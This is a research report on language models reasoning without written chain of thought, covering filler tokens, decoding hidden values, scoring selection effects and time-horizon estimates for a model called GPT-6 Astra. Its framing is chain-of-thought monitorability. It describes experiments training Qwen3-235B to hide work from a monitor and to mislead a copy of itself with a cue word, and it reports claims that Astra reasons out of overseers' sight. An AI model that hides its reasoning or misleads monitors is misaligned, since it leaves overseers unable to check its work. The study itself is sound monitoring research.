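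They tested this by leaving out the slashes and instead pushing some near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the slashes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 72.4% to 75.0%, and changing the activations raised it to 73.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 44.9% with the slashes and to 45.8% with the changed activations.

These gains are small for a benchmark of 500 problems, and both methods depend on settings that the researchers had to tune. Similar gains also don't prove that the two methods work the same way. The models could write out their solutions, so these tests allowed chain of thought.

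The position of the filler matters even more for the comparison. Slashes before the question can change how the model processes every word of it. In a no-CoT test the filler usually comes after the question, where the question's tokens can't attend to it, so the mechanism could only act on the filler itself and the few positions that follow, including the answer. When Shi and colleagues put the slashes at the very end of the input, accuracy fell to zero because the models just kept repeating them. (A label such as "Answer:" after the filler avoids this problem.)

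Still, the equation describes the masked filler in Qwen3-235B well. Filler that can't read the question supplies nearly the same keys and values every time, so it can only take up attention at the answer position and shift the activations there in a way that doesn't depend on the question's content. Baherwani and colleagues likewise mention redistributed attention as a possible cause, along with the shift in token positions. Nobody has yet tried to reproduce Qwen's gain by changing its activations directly.

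### Which explanation fits which case

| Model and task | Evidence | Does the model work on the question at the filler? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, adding facts and solving equations | Lens and transplants | Yes, and the answer depends on it |
| Kimi K2, adding two facts and finding letters | Lens | Probably, but its effect on the answer is untested |
| Qwen3-235B, counting variables | Probes and patching | Possibly |
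| Qwen3-235B, multiplication without examples | Masking | Not as the source of the gain |
| Models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, filler before the question | Direct change to activations | No, because the filler comes first |

The two explanations are compatible, and the same model could benefit in both ways on different tasks. Each team used a test that the other didn't, so it is unclear how much of the contrast between DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B comes from the models and how much from the tasks. Masking the filler in DeepSeek V3 would show how much of its uplift on the equations depends on attention to the question. If the masking result is right, transplanting filler between multiplication problems in Qwen3-235B should have little effect.

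### Why a gain on a chain of steps doesn't show added depth

DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations nearly doubled with filler, although each problem is a chain of steps. In the example from the previous section, the model is given 50 and has to compute 100, then 79, then 158 and finally 129. The improvement might suggest that the dots gave the model time to take these steps one after another.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to compare 500 problems without filler, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with written working. Without filler, the values from each step appeared at the answer position, with the early steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, the values appeared in the same order across layers but were spread over many positions. With written working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down, so the model could start the next step from the first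 layer again.

If dots added serial depth, a later step could appear in a lower layer than the step it depends on. The architecture of a standard transformer is enough to rule this out. The lens results illustrate the depth limit, since they showed no sign of such a reversal, but Brauer and colleagues stress that the comparison is only visual and covers a single task. The lens is also unreliable in early layers.

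The model also had enough layers for the chain, since it solved 31% of the problems without any filler. The dots may have made the individual steps more reliable. To get from 50 to 79, the model has to pick out the right definition, ignore the variables that don't matter, multiply and subtract. Several positions can share this work, or do the same calculation so that one error matters less. The blog post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* likewise says that extra positions help a model that is too narrow for a problem, but not one with too few layers.

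The same caution applies to gains on ordinary mathematics. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt notes that he didn't choose his problems to be easy to split into parallel parts, and that he considers mathematics unusually serial. But his problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and even a single step of arithmetic can include plenty of parallel work, such as the partial products in a multiplication. His results don't settle whether filler helps with anything other than arithmetic.

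A better test of depth would keep each step trivial, make the chain longer, and check whether filler changes the length at which the model starts to fail. The equations task used chains of only one length, so it can't be used to measure that effect.

### Decoding the hidden values without knowing them

The lens results so far required the researchers to know which values to look for. Someone auditing a model would usually not know. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a decoding pipeline that needs no labels and no training:

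1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the second half of the layers. At each layer and position, subtract the average probability that each token gets across all the questions. This generally helps by reducing the influence of tokens that always score high, such as formatting artefacts.
3. Add up the remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
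4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

One such list began with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5", "Np" and "uranium" further down. A judge can work out that the two numbers were probably 5 and 93, the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium.

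The table shows the percentage of correctly answered questions for which the hidden value was among the top two candidates. For two-fact addition, both numbers had to be in the top two. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task | Model | Token list alone | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 94.3 |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 82.3 |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 90.0 |
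| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 90.2 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 |

The judge makes a large difference on some tasks, so the judge might be guessing from general knowledge. Brauer and colleagues checked this with three controls on two-fact addition. When the judge got the list from a different question, accuracy fell to zero for both models. When the list contained only numbers, accuracy fell to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% for Kimi K2, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words in the list but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, accuracy fell to 39.2% and 28.2%, respectively.

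They conclude that the judge picks from candidates in the list and uses the words as context. That is mostly right, but 39.2% is high for a list without the correct numbers. In those cases the judge probably recalled the atomic numbers from the element names. The names came from the model's hidden states, so this is still decoding, but it relies on the judge's knowledge of the subject. On the equations, where the variable names are meaningless, the judge added almost nothing.

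The pipeline can also give hints about why an answer is wrong. With ten dots, both numbers were among DeepSeek V3's top two in 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 34% of the right ones. In those wrong answers, the model had recalled the facts and then failed to add them. The correct sum rarely appeared when the answer was wrong, which is unsurprising because the model was about to give a different one. For capital cities, the hidden name was harder to find when the answer was wrong, so the model had probably failed to recall the city in some of those cases.

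### What decoding can't see

The pipeline can only find what the logit lens can turn into tokens, so it misses computation in the attention patterns and in parts of the residual stream that don't correspond to any token. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose hidden values, such as numbers or cities, have short names. A plan or an intention to deceive would be harder to recognise, though a capable judge might infer it from related words. Brauer and colleagues also didn't test a model trained to hide its computation.

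Even on these tasks, the pipeline recovers values but not the reasoning that connects them. It adds up scores over all layers and positions, so the final list doesn't show the order in which the values arose or how the model combined them. For the equations, the value of each step in the chain was among the top ten numbers in 51% to 97% of problems, but the list doesn't show which numbers were computed from which.

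An empty list also doesn't mean the filler had no effect. In Qwen3-235B's masked multiplication runs, the filler vectors were practically the same for every question, so subtracting the average would leave almost nothing to decode. The model still did better with the filler.

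## Tokens the model writes itself before and within the answer

Unlike fixed filler, tokens that the model writes can carry its intermediate results, and the model determines how many there are. A tester who only asks for an immediate answer doesn't control the content or number of these tokens.

### Filler the model writes itself

Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 systems of equations to solve and told it not to reason in words. The prompt included solved examples in which the answer came right after the filler. The model skipped the filler in 21% of 1,300 attempts, wrote the wrong amount in 7% and wrote out its reasoning in 1%. In the 927 attempts (71%) that followed the format, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

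Every scored reply with dots had the same 25 dots before the answer. In a standard transformer, the vectors at those positions depend only on the text so far, so it doesn't matter whether the model or the tester wrote the dots. Accordingly, prefilled filler raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 31% to 46%, about as much as filler it wrote itself.

Scoring only replies with the right number of dots also rules out the possibility that the model stores information in the number of dots. If a model could write anywhere from 0 to 100 dots, it could store the number 17 by writing 17 of them. The count alone could carry up to 6.7 bits.

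The excluded attempts probably don't explain Kimi's gain. Most of them went straight to the answer, so they were effectively attempts without filler. If 29% of the counting attempts were excluded and those matched the baseline of 28.7%, the score across all counting attempts would still be about 41%.

Baherwani and colleagues compared the two methods in Claude Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause". The table shows the uplift in percentage points.

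| Who wrote the pauses | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Tester (prefilled) | +8.9 | +6.7 |
| Model | +10.2 | +7.7 |

The researchers call self-written pauses the most effective setup, but the differences of 1.3 and 1.0 points are small enough to be due to chance. If the model wrote exactly the pauses that the tester would have supplied, any real difference would have to come from which replies they kept.

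### Replies that reason openly

Models often don't write what the tester asked for. When Baherwani and colleagues told two Claude models to count from 1 to 100 before answering, both often worked through the problem in words. The researchers discarded those replies because they contained a chain of thought. The models reasoned in words more often on harder problems, so the remaining replies were mostly to easier ones.

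Discarding replies in which the model reasons openly can inflate its score. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, of which the model solves 90% without writing out its reasoning, and 50 hard ones, of which it solves 20%. Its true score is 55%. If it reasons openly on 10 of the easy problems and 40 of the hard ones, discarding those replies leaves 40 easy problems and 10 hard ones, on which its expected score is 76%.

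Baherwani and colleagues measured the effect on nested arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of replies with open reasoning and the accuracy of the remaining replies.

| Setup | Opus 4.5: reasoned openly | Opus 4.5: accuracy | Opus 4.6: reasoned openly | Opus 4.6: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the count | 61.1 | 67.4 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| Twice as many solved examples | 0.2 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 80.8 |
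| Tester prefills the reply | 0.3 | 57.0 | – | – |

Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% without filler. Filler seems to add 21.6 points when the model writes it and the researchers discard some replies, but only 11.2 points with a prefill. Almost half of the larger gain comes from selecting which replies to count. If the prefilled score reflects the model's ability to solve all 1,000 problems without writing out its reasoning, it would have solved about 50% of the problems with discarded replies this way, compared with 67% of the others. Doubling the number of solved examples nearly eliminated written reasoning and gave almost the same score as the prefill, which supports this estimate of the selection effect.

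For Opus 4.6, prefilling wasn't available and extra examples only partly worked. Its arithmetic score rose from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler, the largest gain in the comparison of 13 models. The published margins of error give an estimate of how many replies each score is based on. The standard error of a score p from n replies is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the 91.7% score, with a margin of 3.1 points, implies about 80 replies out of 1,000, and the baseline, with a margin of 2.4 points, implies about 410. Both scores are therefore inflated, but the score with filler comes from a much more selective set of problems.

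The score with twice as many examples allows a fairer comparison because it is based on 318 replies, closer to the baseline's 410. It is 19 points above the baseline, but this difference is also uncertain because the two sets of problems still differ and one prompt had more examples. The 30-point gain suggests that filler probably helps Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, but doesn't establish by how much.

GPT-5.2's three-point gain on arithmetic is weaker evidence than its 7.1-point gain on multiplication. The error margins for arithmetic imply that nearly all replies were counted without filler but only about 540 with it, so a difference in which replies were counted could alone have produced the gain. The margins for multiplication match almost the full 1,000 replies.

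### Switching off the reasoning mode

Hybrid models have a thinking mode, in which they first reason in a separate block, and a no-think mode, in which they leave that block empty. A no-think reply can still contain reasoning outside the block. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check three Qwen3 models' no-think replies to mathematics and science questions. It found reasoning in 92–100% of them.

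On competition problems from AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per reply in no-think mode and solved 24%, compared with 63% in thinking mode. The paper's example prompt asks the model to reason step by step, so written reasoning in the reply is expected. Switching modes therefore mainly changes where and how much the model reasons in writing. A no-think score measures performance without chain of thought only if the tester also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning in the visible reply.

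This also matters for training results. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, studied three hybrid models further trained only in no-think mode. They averaged the models' internal vectors in each mode and used the difference between the averages as a direction from no-think towards thinking. Training moved the no-think vectors along this direction, and the replies contained more words typical of written reasoning.

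Liu and Honavar then reversed the shift while the trained models generated their replies. This removed 42–79% of the accuracy gain in the nine trained versions that had improved and shifted towards thinking. Moving the vectors by a similar amount in a random direction had almost no effect, so the loss doesn't seem to come from disturbing the vectors in general. Pushing the untrained models towards thinking raised accuracy by 92–110% of the gain from the best training.

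*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that much of the gain from reinforcement learning in no-think mode comes from thinking behaviour the model already had. A no-think score can therefore rise because the model writes out more of its reasoning, even if its ability to reason silently is unchanged. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B both the no-think command and a prefilled "Answer:", so it had no room to write out its working before the number.

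### Preambles and restated questions

A short preamble is harder to classify than written-out reasoning. Some of Leviathan and colleagues' multiple-choice tests required the model to write "The answer is" followed by a letter. The model writes those words itself, but they are the same for every question, so they contain no intermediate results and work like fixed filler.

A preamble that differs between questions can contain intermediate results. For the sum at the start of this report, a model could write "Subtracting −1901 from 133 gives" before the answer, 2034. That preamble contains the results of five of the six operations, even though it looks like an introduction.

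Models also often restate the question. A word-for-word restatement has the same tokens as a copy supplied by the tester, so tests with supplied copies give a rough idea of what a restatement could add, although the restatement's place in the model's reply might change the effect.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that one extra copy of the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.2% to 55.1% on arithmetic and from 45.2% to 49.2% on competition mathematics. More copies raised the arithmetic score to about 60%. The table compares the percentage accuracy on competition mathematics from repeating the problem and from adding filler tokens.

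| Model | Problem once | Count to 300 | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

For Opus 4.5, copies were no better than counting, which suggests it mainly needed the extra positions. Qwen3-235B gained clearly from copies but not from counting. If a test allows restatements, a model that tends to restate questions could score several points higher than an equally capable one that doesn't.

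A preamble can also act as a cue, regardless of its content. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to answer two school mathematics questions in one reply, with written working for each. The reward depended on the second answer, with a penalty if a monitor found work on the second question in the working for the first. They wanted to see whether the model would hide useful information in the first question's working.

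The trained model wrote empty text in the first part and got 96.5% of the second questions right. Removing that text lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy fully. The model needed something in that position, but the content didn't matter. Because the model could still write out its working for the second question, this test doesn't show what a preamble adds when written reasoning isn't allowed.

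Another experiment in the same paper did produce a private signal in ordinary words. The researchers rewarded the model for answering correctly while writing reasoning that misled an untrained copy of itself. The trained model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. It used the cue word to find its earlier answer, while the untrained copy followed the false argument. Because the researchers trained the model to mislead a reader, the result is not evidence that deployed models do the same in their preambles.

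### Answers of several tokens

A model can run more than one forward pass even when its reply contains only the answer. The product of 4,837 and 2,659 is 12,861,583. If the tokenizer splits this into "12", "861" and "583", the model runs three passes, and the second and third can use the tokens already written.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes how to compute each digit of a product. The digits of both factors are numbered from the right, starting at 0. The total for place k is the sum of all products of two digits, one from each factor, whose place numbers add up to k, plus the carry from the previous place. The last digit of that total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next place.

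| Place | Digit products | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×9 | 63 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 7×5 + 3×9 | 62 + 6 = 68 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 7×6 + 3×5 + 8×9 | 129 + 6 = 135 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 7×2 + 3×6 + 8×5 + 4×9 | 108 + 13 = 121 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 3×2 + 8×6 + 4×5 | 74 + 12 = 86 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 8×2 + 4×6 | 40 + 8 = 48 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 4×2 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 12 | – |

The model writes from left to right, but carries run from right to left, so in the worst case the first token depends on every digit product. Usually an estimate is enough, and here 4,800 × 2,700 gives a number that starts with 12. The last token, "583", depends only on the last three digits of each factor. The middle token is the hardest because it requires both a precise estimate and the carries from the lower digits.

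The model can therefore spread the work over three passes, estimating the leading digits in the first and using another pass for each remaining piece. The limit on serial depth is three times that of a one-token answer, although the model may not use all of it. It also can't correct the "12" if a later pass shows that the estimate was wrong.

The number of passes depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that gives each digit its own token allows eight passes for the same product. Two models can therefore get the same instructions and write the same answer, but with very different numbers of passes. In nested arithmetic, a negative answer may begin with a separate token for the minus sign, which gives the model another pass before it writes any digits.

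In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) tested how earlier digits affect later ones in Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. On one problem, 592 × 392 = 232,064, the two Llama 2 models gave the correct first digit with high confidence, probably because they rounded to 600 × 400. They wrote the correct last digit, 4, in only about 20% of samples, although finding it only requires 2 × 2.

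Supplying the first five digits made the last digit much easier to predict. On products of two five-digit numbers, the average probability of the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 in Llama 2-13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 in Mistral-7B. Each average covers only ten problems, but the same pattern held for most other lengths.

This shows that later parts of an answer can depend strongly on earlier ones, but the earlier digits may not have supplied an intermediate result, since the last digit of a product doesn't depend on the others. A simpler explanation is that the supplied digits showed the model where it was in the number. Without them, the model's most likely output at the last position of 232,064 was the end of the answer. Gambardella and colleagues also suggest that a model may continue differently after wrong digits than after right ones. These models are old and small by current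 standards, so the size of the effect could be quite different in recent ones.

### When filler changes the reply

Filler can also change a score by changing what the model writes after it. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-397B, which stopped giving short answers when the filler was animal names. The table shows how many percentage points its multiplication score moved from 90.6% with some of the 17 kinds of filler that Baherwani and colleagues tried.

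| Filler | Change |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Ellipses | +1.4 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Prime numbers | −10.0 |
| Alphabet | −16.3 |
| The word "pause" | −78.9 |
| American states | −89.7 |
| Animal names | −90.6 |

Other word lists lowered the score about as much as animal names did, and the model broke the answer format in the same way. The smaller losses are more misleading because they look like a moderate drop in ability. The 16-point drop after the alphabet, for example, would also occur if the model broke the format in 18% of replies and multiplied as well as before in the rest.

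The model probably scored 0.0% without solved examples for a similar reason. It solved nine out of ten problems once it had examples, and ten examples are very unlikely to have taught it to multiply, so it more likely failed to give its answers in the expected form. Baherwani and colleagues instead treat the score as a case where filler can't help because the model can't solve the task.

Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B both departed from the requested format. Discarding open reasoning raised Opus 4.6's score, while counting long replies as wrong lowered Qwen's. Neither change measures what the model computed over the filler.

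Gemini 3 Pro may be a less obvious example. In Greenblatt's tests, filler that counted to 100 lowered its arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%. On competition mathematics, filler that counted to 300 raised its score by about seven points. Greenblatt could not prefill this model's replies, so the filler may have changed how it answered the arithmetic problems. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

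Greenblatt checked whether the instructions alone could produce Opus 4.5's gain. When the prompt described a count to 300 but didn't include it, the model scored 45.8% on competition mathematics, close to its score without filler. The gain therefore came from the filler tokens themselves. The model could not write any working before its answer because its response was prefilled with "Answer:".

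## No-chain-of-thought time horizons and what they assume about tokens

A score of 45% on a set of mathematics problems is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the problems are. Researchers therefore convert such scores into a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The best-known time horizon, which covers AI agents that can reason in writing as they work, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). A no-CoT time horizon applies the same method to answers given without written reasoning.

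### From scores to minutes

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how long each task takes a person.
2. Test the model without chain of thought and correct its score for guessing. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a raw score of 70% counts as 60%.
3. Fit a curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The usual choice is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time:

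p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human working time, h is the horizon and a is the steepness. When t = h, p is 50%. If a is 1, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) halve each time t doubles, and a smaller value of a gives a flatter curve.

Under the same formula, if extra tokens multiply the odds of success by r at every task length, they multiply the horizon by r^(1/a). Raising the success rate from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.22, which lengthens the horizon by 22% if a is 1 and by 49% if a is 0.5. The horizon therefore depends more on the token allowance when the curve is flatter.

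Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a no-CoT horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics. He got the human times behind this figure by asking Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical entrant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, would need. If those estimates were all double the real times, the true horizon would be half as long.

The 3.5-minute horizon also includes gains from repetition, because Greenblatt used the score with five copies of the problem wherever the copies helped. Opus 4.5 solved 51.2% of his competition problems with five copies and 45.2% with one, so the extra copies multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.27. With one copy, the horizon would be about 2.8 minutes if a is 1, or 2.3 minutes if a is 0.55. These estimates are rough because they assume that repetition helps equally at every length, but they suggest that the extra copies account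 for a fifth to a third of the horizon.

### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Later that month, researchers ran it on 37 benchmarks from the existing Think Fast suite, 31 with short answers and 6 that require longer output. On the short-answer part, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The same method gave Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours.

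The researchers recognised that this number is not a sensible estimate. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and a perfect score shows that the model's limit lies beyond the benchmark's tasks, but not how far beyond. Astra also solved only 15% of the KenKen number puzzles and 24% of the crossword clues, which people finish fairly quickly. Human working time therefore did not predict well what Astra could solve, and the fitted curve was almost flat, with a steepness of 0.276.

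To constrain the curve for long tasks, the researchers added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The horizon fell to 18.7 minutes and the steepness doubled to 0.554. The table shows the success rates that the two curves predict.

| Human working time | Real benchmarks only (%) | With ten invented benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
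| 1 minute | 80 | 84 |
| 10 minutes | 68 | 59 |
| 1 hour | 56 | 34 |
| 8 hours | 42 | 14 |
| 96 hours | 27 | 4 |

Without the invented benchmarks, the curve predicts that Astra would solve more than a quarter of 96-hour tasks with no written working, which is hard to believe. But adding the invented failures also raises the prediction for one-minute tasks, and it increases the task length at which Astra is predicted to succeed 80% of the time from 60 to about 90 seconds. These predictions rise even though failing at long tasks can't make a model better at short ones, because the curve has only one steepness and lowering one end tends to raise the other.

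The researchers put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. To justify the zeros, they argue that a 32-hour horizon would be implausible, and that a longer suite would surely include some puzzles Astra can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

One reader objected that the zeros largely determine the result. On the real data, Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take two to four hours, and the fitted curve doesn't indicate that its success rate drops to zero on longer tasks. The reader concluded that Astra has no well-defined no-CoT horizon, because its success rate doesn't follow a logistic curve, but that if it had one, it would probably be longer than 8 minutes.

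The researchers tested how much the horizon depends on the invented benchmarks by varying their number and the length of the shortest one. The table gives the median horizon over 2,000 random resamplings of the data. With no invented benchmarks, the median was 7.2 hours, compared with 2.5 hours from the single fit.

| Shortest invented benchmark | 1 added | 3 added | 10 added | 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
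| 1 hour | 1.1 h | 37 min | 18 min | 13 min |
| 2 hours | 1.1 h | 39 min | 21 min | 16 min |
| 8 hours | 1.3 h | 47 min | 28 min | 21 min |
| 32 hours | 1.6 h | 60 min | 36 min | 28 min |

Adding a single imaginary benchmark cuts the median from 7.2 hours to between 1.1 and 1.6 hours. The objection is therefore right about the upper end of the range, which comes from the assumption, not from Astra's results. The lower end has better support. The real benchmarks alone give a lower limit of 13 minutes, and leaving out the saturated ones gives a horizon of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low.

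An average over such different tasks also hides a lot. The researchers could fit a usable curve to 16 of the individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Astra's accuracy (%) | Horizon from the single fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 70 | 23 seconds |
| KenKen | 15 | 32 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 78 | 37 seconds |
| Sudoku | 31 | 2.7 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract patterns) | 55 | 4.6 minutes |
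| Competition mathematics | 77 | 15.2 minutes |
| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions | 54 | 1.5 hours |

Eight of the 16 horizons are under 4 minutes. The selection leaves out the benchmarks that have become too easy for Astra, so these short horizons don't show that it is barely better than GPT-5.5. Astra's accuracy was at least as high as GPT-5.5's on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 28% to 92% on ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of abstract patterns. The improvement is clear from the raw scores, even though the horizon in minutes is very uncertain.

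### What counts as a short answer

The 18.7-minute figure covers only the short-answer tasks, which the researchers describe as having single-token output. A crossword answer or a decoded message can take several tokens, depending on the tokenizer. The researchers set Astra's reasoning effort to low, so the claim that it did no hidden reasoning relies on the interface's count of zero reasoning tokens.

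Including the six generation tasks raises the adjusted horizon from 18.7 to 25.4 minutes and the unadjusted one from 2.5 to 4.1 hours. These tasks include programming-contest problems, linguistics puzzles and hiding messages in ordinary text. The later lines of a program can build on the earlier ones, so a model could score high on such tasks with much less silent reasoning than it would need for the same score on tasks with one-token answers.

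The difference of almost seven minutes is still a poor measure of what longer answers add, because the six tasks also differ from the other 31 in subject and difficulty, and the two intervals overlap heavily (8 minutes to 1 hour, and 13 minutes to 1.3 hours). A better comparison would use the same problems in both formats, for example by asking for a program in one test and for that program's output in the other.

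### The UK institute's figure of 40 minutes

UK AISI's December figure for Astra was about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for the models it had tested before. The Astra figure comes only from mathematics problems, and both figures are estimates of how long the problems would take strong competition students. 凤凰网's account doesn't give the token allowance used, or the success rate required to count as solving problems of a given length.

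The closest figure from the September tests is 15.2 minutes, for competition mathematics. The token allowance alone could produce a gap of this size. Counting to 500 before the answer raised Astra's accuracy on that benchmark from 77.1% to 89.5%, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.5. If a is 1, this would raise the time horizon from 15.2 minutes to about 38. This is only one possible explanation, because UK AISI may have used no filler, and its problems and reference group may also differ. But a difference between 15 and 40 minutes means little unless both tests used the same allowance.

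Ratios within a single test are more informative because errors in the human times partly cancel out. The adjusted September estimate is about six times GPT-5.5's horizon, and UK AISI's figure is almost seven times the previous maximum. Before Astra, the no-CoT horizon had been doubling about once a year. At that pace, a sixfold increase would have taken more than two and a half years.

### Better pretraining as an explanation

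Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI that includes Jakub Pachocki, studied how stages of model development affect no-CoT ability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They found that it improves as the perplexity of the base model (the network after pretraining and before any further training) falls, and also with some changes to the architecture. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

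Pretraining mainly aims to lower perplexity, so this result suggests that silent reasoning improves as a by-product of making models better in general. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent, though they call no-CoT ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous author draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Draganover also asks all leading AI companies to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

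Better pretraining can lengthen the horizon without adding any layers. A model might learn to do in two layers what used to take four, or memorize a fact it once had to derive from two others. It could then fit more reasoning steps into the same serial depth. But a correlation with perplexity doesn't show that this happens, because newer models often differ in size and design as well as in how well they predict text.

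### Whether the same number of tokens means the same computation

A token allowance fixes the number of positions between question and answer, but not the amount of computation at each one. A looped model that runs its layers twice does twice the computation over the same 300 filler tokens as a model that runs them once, and has twice the serial depth.

Fortune reported that Astra loops its layers, but this is uncertain because the evidence consists of press reports and OpenAI's replies. The Information reported that a new technique had improved Astra's results and might have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes this account and denies that Astra reasons in a layer hidden from its overseers, according to *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. The company acknowledges that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, but says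 it didn't intend this.

The most reliable public information is Pachocki's statement that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This allows some looping, since a model with as many layers as GPT-4 could run them all twice. If the depth is per token, a comparison of Astra and GPT-4 at equal token counts could be off by a factor of two in serial depth, or by more if Astra's loops share a KV cache.

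A factor of two could also matter more than it seems. Suppose a model stores many of its facts in its lower layers. If it needs one fact to look up the next, but the first only becomes available in layer 40, it may be too late to retrieve the second from layer 15. A looped model runs the information through the same layers again, so it could retrieve the second fact on the next pass. It also carries the whole residual stream, which holds far more information than a token could, into the next loop. A researcher who tested Astra on chains of facts proposed this explanation, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it on Astra.

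### Chains of facts

That researcher wrote 24 prompts, most of which require several linked facts, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor. The questions in this group differ in how directly they identify the city.

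| How the question identifies the city | Facts or steps needed | Astra (%) | Sol (%) | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 3 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Adding the last step, recalling Einstein's birthplace, cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. Because the birthplace is well known, the drop looks more like a limit on the length of the chain than a gap in the model's knowledge. But this is only one question, and repeated runs of the same prompt can't show whether other chains fail at the same point. The difference between 70% and 62% is small enough that it could be chance.

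The researcher puts Astra's limit at four or five linked facts when some are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra made no errors on the Think Fast suite's lookup benchmark, which has chains of up to ten links, so chain length alone doesn't explain the limit.

The researcher had suspected that Astra's long time horizon came from training on the test problems, but thought this less likely after Astra also did well on newly written questions. However, most of the questions that Astra fails would take a person who knows the relevant facts less than two minutes. A horizon of 15 or 40 minutes on mathematics therefore doesn't mean that Astra can, without chain of thought, do every task of that length, such as making a plan with many dependent steps.

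### LatentMathBench

Chains of arithmetic test serial reasoning more directly, because a tester can lengthen them without relying on rare facts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models had to look up a value at each step and combine it with a running result. Without chain of thought, even large models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond about six steps.

The blog post *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* introduces LatentMathBench, a benchmark designed with looped models in mind. Each prompt sets a few variables to small numbers and then changes them line by line:

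```
b = b - d  # think: b is now ...
```

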